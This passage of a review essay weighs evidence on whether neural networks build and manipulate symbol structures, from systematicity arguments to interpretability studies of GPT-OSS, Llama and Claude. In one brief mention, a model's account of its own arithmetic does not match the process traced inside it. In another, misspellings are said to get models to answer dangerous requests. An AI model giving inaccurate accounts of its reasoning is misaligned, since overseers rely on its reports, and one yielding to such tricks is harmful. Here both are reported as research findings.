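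Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, arguing that Block's machine shows its lack of intelligence in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine, which by Block's rough estimate would have to store 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. A logically possible machine is enough to refute a definition of intelligence, but someone testing a real machine can ignore explanations that physics rules out.

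In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) calculated how long such a table could keep up a conversation. Speech at 200 words a minute carries about 17 bits of information a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. Shieber generously allowed the machine to store one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10^−35 metres across. But a bigger memory takes longer to search, because signals can't travel faster than light. Under these two limits, the table could cover about 27 seconds of conversation. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

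A chatbot that talks sensibly for an hour is therefore not a lookup table, but it could still work in many other ways. Block also imagines a computer that types whatever a particular person would type by calculating the movements of all the particles in that person's body. It needs no gigantic table because it solves the same equations over and over, but its rules are about particles, not words.

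### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Pylyshyn and the philosopher Jerry Fodor based their case for symbols on the observation that people who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Likewise, anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can think that cats chase dogs. They call this link between abilities systematicity.

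A person who memorised a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers have gaps like this in their vocabulary, because they learn most words separately, but not in their grammar.

Symbol structures would explain the difference. Suppose a speaker knows the phrases "John" and "the girl", the verb "loves", and the rule that a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase make a sentence. The speaker can then form all four sentences the rule allows, including "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thoughts must have parts for the same reason. They expect this to be true of animals too, since it would be odd if we could train an animal to pick the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but never the one in which the triangle is larger.

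A neural network doesn't need to have such parts. It could have one unit for "John loves the girl" and another, unrelated unit for "the girl loves John". Breaking the thoughts into features doesn't necessarily connect the two. If the features of the first thought are "John as the one who loves" and "the girl as the one who is loved", the reverse thought needs two different features, and a network could have the first pair without the second.

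Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that engineers could build a network in which John remains the same item in both roles. They reply that such a network would only implement a symbol system, and that psychologists should then study the symbols. *Systematicity redux* describes this as a dilemma: a network theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to that language.

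### Where critics disagree

Critics have disputed almost every step of the argument. Some deny that people are as systematic as it assumes. Kenneth Aizawa denies that symbols explain systematicity. According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Aizawa imagines a Turing machine whose alphabet consists of words such as "John", "Mary" and "loves". Even with these symbols, the machine might be able to write "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", because its table of rules might allow only "John" to come first.

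In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) agree that someone could design a symbol system with such gaps, but note that this would take an extra rule. They argue that symbol systems, unlike networks, are systematic by default. This defence is reasonable, but it weakens the argument, because networks would also be systematic by default if ordinary training reliably made them systematic.

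Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reject two other premises. They point out that researchers had already built networks that represent structure, so a lack of structure can't distinguish networks from symbol systems. They agree that networks may implement symbol systems but deny that this makes networks irrelevant to psychology. For example, the brain is too slow to add a million and a million by moving 1 at a time from one number to the other, so facts about implementation help show which program people use.

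Researchers also disagree about what would count as meeting the challenge. They had proposed many networks by 1994, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether these met it. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) notes that Fodor and Pylyshyn were describing how a mind represents things, not how it behaves.

Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this with a language that has only four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. It is probably easiest to store as a list. A speaker with the complete list would behave perfectly systematically, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four sentences and none knows only three. On this understanding of the challenge, systematic behaviour alone can't meet it.

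### Lake and Baroni's experiment

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to meet the challenge by comparing a network with people. They gave 25 people 14 examples of made-up words translated into rows of coloured circles. Some words stood for colours, and others were instructions. If "dax" means red and "dax blicket" means three red circles, then "blicket" probably means "three times". Anyone who then learns that "kiki" means blue can work out that "kiki blicket" means three blue circles. The participants translated ten new phrases of this kind, some much longer, and 80.7 per cent of their answers followed the rules exactly.

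The network was an ordinary transformer, trained on a long series of short exercises, each with a new made-up grammar, some examples and some questions. Researchers call this meta-learning, because the network is trained to learn from examples. Lake and Baroni then fixed its weights and gave it the same test as the people. It got 82.4 per cent right when its answers were sampled from its probabilities. When it gave its likeliest answers, its most successful version got them all right.

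The closeness of 82.4 to 80.7 is less impressive because Lake and Baroni trained the network to make human mistakes too. During training, they sometimes gave it a typical human error as the correct answer, about as often as people made such errors. The perfect score is better evidence that the network had learned to combine words.

Later tests showed gaps in this ability. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) found that 179 of 200 validation exercises used rule combinations that had already appeared in training with different words and colours. The network could have done well on these by remembering the combinations and working out which word went with which rule.

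Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. They wrote 100 new phrases at random and tried each with every pairing of words and colours. The network translated 51 phrases correctly with every pairing, 24 with only some pairings, and 25 with none.

On one phrase that combined three instructions, the network's accuracy was 62 per cent when green was the colour that had appeared only once, on its own, in the examples, but 16 per cent when that colour was yellow. Swapping green and yellow should make no difference to a system that treats colours as arbitrary labels, so the network failed this behavioural version of Harnad's replacement test.

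Changing a number caused problems too. The network could learn words for repeating something two to eight times, although it did worse with the higher numbers. It couldn't learn a word for nine times, or one for once. The rules in its training had always produced between two and eight circles. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules that produced four circles, it couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times.

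These results show that the network hadn't learned repetition as a general rule. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, but they didn't test people on the new phrases. The network was also small, with a tiny vocabulary, so its failures are weak evidence about large language models.

### Symbols as a description of the problem

In a broader argument, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues consider three abilities that scientists have used as evidence that people think in symbols: combining familiar ideas in new ways, producing sentences nobody has said before, and learning from a few examples. They argue that networks now do these things about as well as people when both are held to the same standards. If so, the abilities no longer show that human minds are symbolic.

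Language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have been in their training data. A study of GPT-2, an early language model, found that about 67 per cent of the sentences it generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared.

The evidence on fast learning concerns how a learner chooses between rules that fit the same examples. Suppose a learner is told that "1, 2 → 3" is valid and asked for another valid string. One learner might suggest "3, 4 → 5", which continues the counting. Another might suggest "3, 4 → 3", which reuses a character. Until recently, only symbolic models chose as people do, but meta-learning can give networks similar preferences.

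Griffiths and colleagues keep a role for symbols by using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the process that solves it. We can explain a bird's flight by aerodynamics, which covers what any wing has to do, or by feathers and muscles. They think that symbols describe the problem, while vectors and arithmetic describe the process. Grammar, for example, specifies which English sentences are correct, and a network trained on English learns to approximate it. We can then use grammar to explain why it writes "the dogs are barking", even if the network contains no grammatical rules.

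They concede several limits. A misspelling or a change in capitalisation can make a model give an unsafe answer to a dangerous request. Language models learn from trillions of words, while people need perhaps 10 million to 100 million, and models trained on so little text are much less capable. The networks also acquire these abilities only after training on the products of symbolic systems, such as language, mathematics and computer code.

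That last point gives Fodor and Pylyshyn a possible reply. A network might be systematic because the people who wrote its training data were, much as Block's machine is witty because its programmers were. The comparison is imperfect because language models write sentences that nobody wrote for them. But people must have been systematic before there was any systematic text to learn from, and the success of networks trained on that text doesn't explain how people came to be systematic.

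The argument also depends on networks not having symbols inside. If training leads a network to build symbol structures out of its vectors, its abilities are not evidence that a system can have them without symbols. Griffiths and colleagues recognise this, and say that defending symbols as part of the process requires new kinds of evidence or a better understanding of how networks might implement symbol systems.

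### Long puzzles

A system that follows a rule exactly should be able to keep following it as a problem gets longer. The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient test because adding a disk leaves the rules unchanged but roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution, which is 2^*n* − 1 moves for *n* disks.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right with five disks, which take 31 moves, but began to fail at about eight, which take 255. Beyond a certain point, the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they were well below their output limit. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

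A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), asked models for a short computer program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of the solution itself. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly always succeeded. The program can be short because it repeats the same steps for each smaller stack. It moves everything above the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the rest on top of it.

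The full solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000 tokens, fewer than two per move, so no model could have written it out. But the token limit can't explain the failures with eight disks, because that solution has 255 moves and would take only about 2,550 tokens at ten tokens a move.

Occasional slips are a better explanation. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, its chance of getting through *L* moves without a mistake is *p* to the power *L*. The table shows this chance for a model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves.

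| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, give the same formula. They also suggest that a model's performance should decline gradually if it follows an algorithm and collapse abruptly if it relies on rough patterns. The table casts doubt on this test, because a clerk who knows the right method but slips once in a thousand moves would also go from usually succeeding to almost always failing over just a few extra disks.

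A constant rate of slips doesn't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks, but with twelve it made its first mistake before the fiftieth move. It also failed after about four moves of a river-crossing puzzle that takes only eleven to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web, so models may have seen few examples. If so, the models relied on familiarity more than a general method would. The *Comment* argues instead that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes almost no thought, while other puzzles require a search, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

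Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which were newer than those in the Apple study. The six models did well on easy versions, but accuracy often fell by more than 50 per cent beyond a certain difficulty. That difficulty varied with the puzzle. Stronger models have come out since.

A system built from language models can also get much further than a single model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one called MAKER, which solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. The puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and a system has to make fewer than one mistake in about 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of finishing it without an error. So networks can be part of a system that follows a rule almost perfectly, even if a single network alone makes mistakes.

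### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A mathematical proof in a formal language also requires exact symbols, and finding one is far harder than moving disks. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's language model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the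 Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Lean's checker follows rules about the form of expressions, much as Turing's clerk does, and rejects any proof with an invalid step. Claude can't have memorised the proof, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. The proof is therefore the strongest evidence so far that a neural network can help produce very long and exact symbolic work on a new problem. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks can only imitate reasoning in their training data.

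The proof is weaker evidence of how reliable Claude is from one line to the next. Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Lean also reports errors, so an author can correct invalid lines before publishing, and the finished text doesn't show how many there were. People similarly check long calculations and rub out their mistakes.

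The proof also doesn't settle the dispute between Marcus and Hinton. Marcus could say that Claude has learned to manipulate symbols internally, while Hinton could say that it thinks in vectors and that the symbols are only in the text. Either kind of network could write a valid proof, and Lean checks only the text of the proof.

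## Whether networks build symbol structures out of vectors

Researchers test the representation claim by examining a network's vectors, so they first needed an exact proposal for what a symbol structure made of numbers would look like.

### The binding problem and tensor products

The simplest way to represent several things in one vector is to add together a vector for each one. Much research on how language models work internally assumes that networks do this. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, if "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5).

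Adding vectors discards their order. If we leave out the verb and let "cats" be (1, 0) and "dogs" be (0, 1), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to (1, 1). The expressions 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 would also get the same vector as each other. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a network can tie each item to its position.

A network could have one vector for cats as the subject and an unrelated one for cats as the object. Such a network would need 500,000 vectors to represent 50,000 words in ten positions, and nothing it learned about cats as subjects would carry over to cats as objects. Fodor and Pylyshyn had this kind of network in mind when they said that networks needn't be systematic.

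In 1990, Smolensky proposed a better solution, the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of elements, called fillers, each paired with a position, called a role. Each filler and each role has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector and arrange the products in a grid. We then add up the grids for all the pairs to represent the whole structure.

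Let "subject" be (1, 0) and "object" be (0, 1), and keep the earlier vectors for cats and dogs. Cats as the subject gives a grid with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and dogs as the object gives one with the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum represents "cats chase dogs" and has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). For "dogs chase cats", dogs as the subject gives the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and cats as the object gives (0, 1) and (0, 0). Their sum has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the two sentences have different representations although they use the same four vectors.

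We can also get the words back out of a grid. To find the subject, we multiply each row by the subject vector, number by number, and add up the products. The rows of the first grid give 1 and 0, which is the vector for cats, and the rows of the second give 0 and 1, which is the vector for dogs.

This works even if the vectors overlap. Let "cats" be (0.9, 0.2), "dogs" (0.3, 0.8), "subject" (1, 0) and "object" (1, 1). The grid for "cats chase dogs" then has the rows (1.2, 0.3) and (1.0, 0.8). The vector for "cats" is not a row or column of this grid, but taking the dot product of each row with (1, −1) recovers it as (0.9, 0.2), because (1, −1) cancels everything bound to "object" and keeps everything bound to "subject". Every role has such a vector as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

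A network could also store the grid in a scrambled form. If we number the letters A = 1, B = 2, C = 3, the pair CA is (3, 1). Replacing the two numbers with their sum and difference turns CA into (4, 2) and AC into (4, −2). A person would struggle to find the letters in a long list of numbers mixed this way, but a network can undo the mixing with one round of multiplying and adding. So a block of decimals that looks unreadable may still have an orderly structure.

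### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

Smolensky intended tensor products as a way to design networks. McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, ask whether ordinary networks develop them through training. They introduce their method, DISCOVER, with a network that reverses lists of letters. The network's encoder reads the letters and produces a single vector, and its decoder turns that vector into the reversed list, so the vector must record which letters appeared and in what order.

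DISCOVER trains a second model to produce the same vectors as the encoder. The second model has to use the tensor product formula, followed by a fixed mixing of the numbers. Training sets only the vectors for the fillers, the vectors for the roles, and the mixing. The researchers then give the decoder the formula's vector in place of the encoder's and count how often it still produces the whole list correctly, which they call the approximation accuracy.

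The researcher has to choose the roles in advance. McCoy and colleagues tried five schemes, which the table shows for the list Q M Z C.

| Scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right to left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after |
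| Neighbours | start and M | Q and Z | M and C | Z and end |
| No order | present | present | present | present |

All ten trained copies of the reversing network reversed new lists perfectly. With bidirectional roles, the approximation accuracy was at least 99.98 per cent for every copy. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, but left-to-right roles did poorly. That makes sense, since a network that reverses a list has to output the last letter first.

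This result is impressive because the formula is rigid. With left-to-right roles, for example, the vector for QMZ, minus the vector for QS, plus the vector for VS, must equal the vector for VMZ. Most ways of assigning vectors to lists break this rule. Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can match a network to almost any algorithm, but a map this constrained can fail, and it did fail when given the wrong roles.

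McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four kinds of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving letters from its two ends. Three of the kinds were plain layered networks, recurrent networks that read one letter at a time, and transformers. The fourth was a transformer whose decoder had access to only one of the encoder's vectors, so that vector had to encode the whole list. Bidirectional roles worked in all twelve combinations, with an average accuracy of 97.3 per cent in the worst case and above 99 per cent in the other eleven.

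The neighbour scheme did worse than the bidirectional scheme every time, even though it has 729 possible roles and the bidirectional scheme has only 21, so having more roles doesn't explain a scheme's success. The networks kept the structure that their task required. The scheme without order failed on all three tasks, but it worked for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter.

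The bidirectional scheme contains both one-way schemes, so it also fits a network that counts from only one end. A good fit shows that some tensor product closely matches the network, but not that the network uses every distinction in the scheme.

### Tests on language models

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, because every layer produces a vector for each token. McCoy and colleagues therefore began with the vectors at the full stop. Each position in these models can't use information from later positions, so the full stop is the first place where the network could combine information from the whole sentence.

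They studied seven models with public weights: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. The inputs were lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and longer sentences with varied grammar. To check that the full stop's vector held the information, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding words from it. They counted a reconstruction as correct only if every word was right. The network got all of the simple sentences right, and usually more than 85 per cent of the lists and more than half of the longer sentences.

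They then fed vectors from the formula to the reconstructing network. With suitable roles, the network did about as well on lists as it had with the real vectors, and it was perfect on simple sentences. On the longer sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar. The full stop apparently stored something closer to a numbered list of words than a tree diagram of the sentence's grammar.

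On the longer sentences, the reconstructing network was more accurate with the formula's vectors than with the real ones, although it had trained only on real ones. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it got 96 per cent right with the formula's vectors and 71 per cent with the real ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model builds a tensor product imperfectly, and that the formula produces the same tensor product without the imperfections.

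These experiments show that the structure is present, but not that the language model uses it, because a separate network read it. To address this, the next experiment gave GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, six tasks from arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. The model had to work out sums such as 7 + −6 × 3, choose the conclusion that follows from two premises, predict the output of a short program, and rewrite sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions.

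This time the researchers replaced the input's vectors with the formula's vectors at every token and in all 25 layers, and GPT-OSS had to answer using those. They left the vectors for the instructions alone, since the instructions were the same every time. In the best scheme, each token's vector held that token and all the earlier ones, with roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter in the list called x". The model's accuracy under this scheme stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task. Schemes in which each vector held only its own token did worse, so GPT-OSS seems to pack several bound pairs into one vector.

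### Editing one part of a structure

If a vector is a sum of bound pairs, we should be able to change one pair and leave the rest alone. To turn QMZ into QMU, we subtract the vector for "Z in third place" and add the vector for "U in third place". This changes every number in the network's vector by a small, exact amount.

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, and on average 90.3 per cent of the edits had the intended effect. For example, the model normally answers −14 when given −2 + 3 × −4, but it should answer −34 after an edit that replaces the 3 with an 8. Edits of this kind worked 97.8 per cent of the time. Edits that changed which function a program called worked 95 per cent of the time, and edits that changed which list the function received worked 96 per cent of the time.

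They could also move a word without changing it. If the input was "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the edit would detach "polite" from the object and attach it to the subject. GPT-OSS then behaved as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". This worked 98 per cent of the time in the present-tense task. Moving a whole relative clause worked 95.8 per cent of the time, even though a verb in the clause sometimes had to change from singular to plural to match its new noun.

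The researchers could usually replace a word by editing only the vectors at its position. To move a word, they had to edit the vectors at other positions too, so information about structure seems to be spread across the sentence. Edits that followed grammar also worked far better than edits that followed only word order. This differs from the result for full stops, perhaps because the model needs grammatical roles to rewrite a sentence but not to store one.

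The edits are better evidence for the representation claim than the replacements because they show that the model responds to the separate parts. Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed that passing a swap test doesn't prove a network uses a feature. But an edit would be unlikely to move a clause and make the right verb agree by accident.

### New combinations of words and roles

A tensor product is supposed to combine any filler with any role, but the formula could instead learn an unrelated vector for each pair in its training data. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs from DISCOVER's training, then tested it on lists containing at least one of them. In the letter experiments, for example, DISCOVER's training data included no lists with C in third place, although the network under study had been given such lists.

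If the network stored each pair separately, the formula could not predict the new vectors. At best, one could place the familiar letters and guess the order of the rest. Three unfamiliar letters have six possible orders, so a guess would be right one time in six. DISCOVER did much better than this for nearly all the networks, including all seven language models in the full-stop experiments. The exceptions were the standard transformer trained to interleave letters and GPT-OSS doing arithmetic.

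This result bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge because it concerns how networks represent things, not just how they behave. But it only covers pairs the network itself had been able to learn. Other researchers have found that networks often fail when a word appears in a new position. In one experiment, a network trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop orderly representations only for combinations it was trained on.

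McCoy and colleagues acknowledge two larger gaps. First, the experimenter supplies the roles, so the method tests a guess about the structure rather than finding it unaided. Soulos and colleagues developed a version in 2020 that finds its own roles, but the new experiments don't use it. Second, the results show what the finished vectors look like but not how the network makes them. McCoy and colleagues compare this to describing a bird's feather without studying how feathers grow. They don't claim that networks calculate tensor products, and other schemes for binding vectors would also fit, as special cases of their formula.

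Their use of "symbol" is also broader than this report's definition, because the formula doesn't require a filler's vector to be arbitrary. "Cat" and "dog" can have similar vectors and still take any role. The fillers and roles do fit Touretzky's definition of symbols as things that combine systematically.

### Attention heads that work with variables

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues looked for the steps that a language model carries out on such structures. They used a puzzle in which meaningless tokens follow a pattern. A prompt might contain "iac ilege iac", then "ptest yi ptest", then "ks ixe", and the model has to supply "ks". The pattern here is ABA. In other prompts it is ABB, and the answer would be "ixe". Marcus used patterns like these in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn rules.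 The tokens are random, so a model can't rely on which ones usually go together. Llama 3.1 70B got 95 per cent right after two examples.

Yang and colleagues traced this ability to three kinds of attention head. Each attention step has several heads running in parallel, and each head takes its own weighted average. A head sets its weights by comparing a vector from the current position, the query, with a vector from each earlier position, the key. It then uses those weights to average a third set of vectors, the values.

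Heads in the early layers, which the researchers call symbol abstraction heads, turn tokens into variables. At the second "iac", such a head finds the matching token at the start of the example. It mainly retrieves the position of the match, not the token itself, so its output represents "same as the first", or A. At the end of the prompt, symbolic induction heads in the middle layers attend to the last item of each completed example, find A there, and predict that A comes next. Retrieval heads in later layers find the token that A stands for in the unfinished example, "ks", and retrieve it.

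To test this, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts with different patterns but the same right answer. One prompt might contain "iac ilege iac" (ABA) and end with "ks ixe", while the other contained "ilege iac iac" (ABB) and ended with "ixe ks". The answer to both is "ks". They then copied a head's output from the second prompt into the first. If the head carried the token, the answer would still be "ks". If it carried the variable, the model would follow ABB and answer "ixe". Copying the output of early heads produced the switch to "ixe" at the last item of each example, and copying that of middle heads produced it at the end of the prompt. A similar test, which kept the pattern the same and swapped the final tokens, identified the retrieval heads.

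The heads were also necessary. When the researchers switched off the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they switched off other heads in the same layers instead, they saw a comparable effect only after removing almost all the heads in the model.

The heads' outputs still contained traces of the particular tokens, so they weren't purely abstract. But a simple decoder that learned to tell ABA from ABB with one set of tokens was over 98 per cent accurate with a completely different set, so part of each output must represent the pattern in the same way whatever the tokens are.

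Yang and colleagues found all three kinds of head in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Four versions of GPT-2, which were bad at the puzzle, didn't show clear evidence of the first kind. The team also found the same three stages when they tested Llama on analogies between strings of letters and between words. But the heads that mattered for word analogies were often different, and heads' importance for one relation could even be negatively correlated with their importance for another. A LISP program would use the same instructions to look up any variable, so these results look more like evidence of a common strategy than of a general-purpose symbol processor.

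Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* followed the three stages in three model families as the number of examples grew. The stages were working before the models became accurate. Between one example and ten, the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold. Copying activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 17 to 88 per cent on prompts with one example and from 1 to 56 per cent on prompts with none. The examples therefore seem to strengthen a process the model already has.

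### The effect of training data

Nobody designed these heads, and a very small transformer can develop something similar. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that a two-layer model learned to continue abstract patterns.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB puzzles. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads in the first layer, but never developed the other two kinds. Instead, later layers gradually rotated the vector at the end of the prompt, by an amount that depended on the pattern, until the right token was in the place from which the network reads its answer.

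Li and Webb measured how much each network relied on an abstract pattern. They averaged the vectors at the third token over many ABA prompts, did the same for many ABB prompts, and subtracted the ABA average from the ABB average. Adding this difference to the vector in a new ABA prompt should make the network follow ABB, and the "flip rate" is how often it does.

The flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training data was. Networks trained on 200 examples failed to learn the task and had a flip rate near zero, while those trained on 100,000 had a rate of 100 per cent. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the rate was 5 per cent for two patterns and 95 per cent for ten. The two-pattern networks still solved new puzzles well, but by some other method. If their training continued long after they had become accurate, their flip rate eventually rose sharply.

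In another experiment, some tokens appeared only as A during training, and others only as B. When every token had a fixed role, the networks still solved ordinary puzzles almost perfectly, but the flip rate fell to near zero. They could solve the puzzles just by knowing which tokens were As. Such networks failed when Li and Webb swapped the roles if the vocabulary was small, but succeeded with larger vocabularies.

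Two networks of the same design can give the same right answers even if only one of them uses an abstract variable. The difference may show up only in an unusual test or in the networks' vectors.

The design of the network mattered much less than the data. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling variables, such as the separation of queries, keys and values, and the flip rate stayed high. It was also 100 per cent in a plain layered network with no attention, although that network took about twice as long to train. They found similar results on a second task, in which a network had to read something like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and answer "tall". The networks therefore learned a form of symbol manipulation that nobody had built in, but they needed up to millions of examples of a puzzle with five tokens, so they provide little evidence about how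 infants learn to do it.

### How language models add

Arithmetic should be the easiest place to find symbol manipulation, since schoolchildren learn it as a set of rules for digits. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer immediately.

Researchers built a replacement for part of a model out of 30 million "features", units that tend to respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. They then mapped which features influenced which others as the answer was computed. Because the map describes the replacement, they tested its predictions by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

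Claude used two main paths at once to add 36 and 59. In the path that estimated the sum, features for "add something near 57" led to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and then to "the sum is near 92". In the path that found only the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to "the sum ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

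This method never carries a 1, and it works if the estimate is within five of the true sum. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Its training data contains many explanations by people of how to add, and learning to repeat them is separate from learning to add.

The same feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in some surprising places, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to predict the year. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. This rule about last digits is fairly abstract because it works equally well in sums and in references, though it covers only one pair of digits.

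*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes language models as doing arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. One neuron it analyses, in the thirtieth layer of a model, raises the scores of the tokens "5", "005" and "05". The paper assigns this neuron to two heuristics, one for answers between 4 and 6 and the other for answers with the digit pattern 005. Many such neurons together can favour the right answer, though no single one can do a sum.

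Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes that capture only a small part of what the model does. They also studied a model that had to answer at once, whereas a model that writes out its steps can follow the school method in its text, however its layers compute each token.

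### The format of a representation and the procedure that uses it

These findings mostly concern different things, so they conflict less than they first appear to. McCoy and colleagues could replace GPT-OSS's vectors with symbol structures while it did arithmetic, but Claude seems to add by combining rough estimates with remembered digits. DISCOVER describes how a network stores the problem, for example that 3 is the second number and is to be multiplied. Tracing describes how a network gets from the problem to the answer. Even in the DISCOVER experiment, GPT-OSS still did its own calculation on the formula's vectors. A network could therefore store "36 + 59" as two numerals and a plus sign and still estimate the answer.

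On the evidence so far, language models add numbers roughly as Chalmers suggested, with a structured input and a less tidy calculation. This may be related to DISCOVER's results on arithmetic, the task on which it fitted GPT-OSS least closely and failed to predict new combinations. However, GPT-OSS and Claude are different models and may not add in the same way.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit this distinction neatly. Yang and colleagues studied a procedure, and in the pattern puzzles that procedure worked with variables. Claude's last-digit path is also more symbolic than its approximate path. It resembles a line in a Turing machine's table because it depends on which digits are present, not on how large the numbers are. The approximate path depends on size, and nearby numbers have similar effects in it, as Hinton and Smolensky would expect. Claude can therefore use both kinds of process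 to compute a single sum.

Lindsey and colleagues found another mixture when Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". So the state acts like a variable whose value can change. But a more direct path from Dallas to Austin was also active. And while a variable in a program accepts any value of the right type equally easily, the researchers sometimes had to strengthen the features of a place that wasn't an American state to change the answer.

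McCoy and colleagues think that networks in general approximate symbol systems but don't exactly implement them, and that we still need symbols to explain what networks do. Smolensky has held a version of this view since 1988.

The 90.3 per cent average for edits to GPT-OSS is weak support for this position, since some edits may have failed only because the researchers' roles were slightly wrong. The full-stop experiment is better evidence, because the cleaned-up vectors worked better than the real ones. But calling them "cleaned-up" assumes that whatever the formula left out was noise. It might have been information that GPT-OSS needed to predict the next sentence but that interfered with reconstructing the last one.

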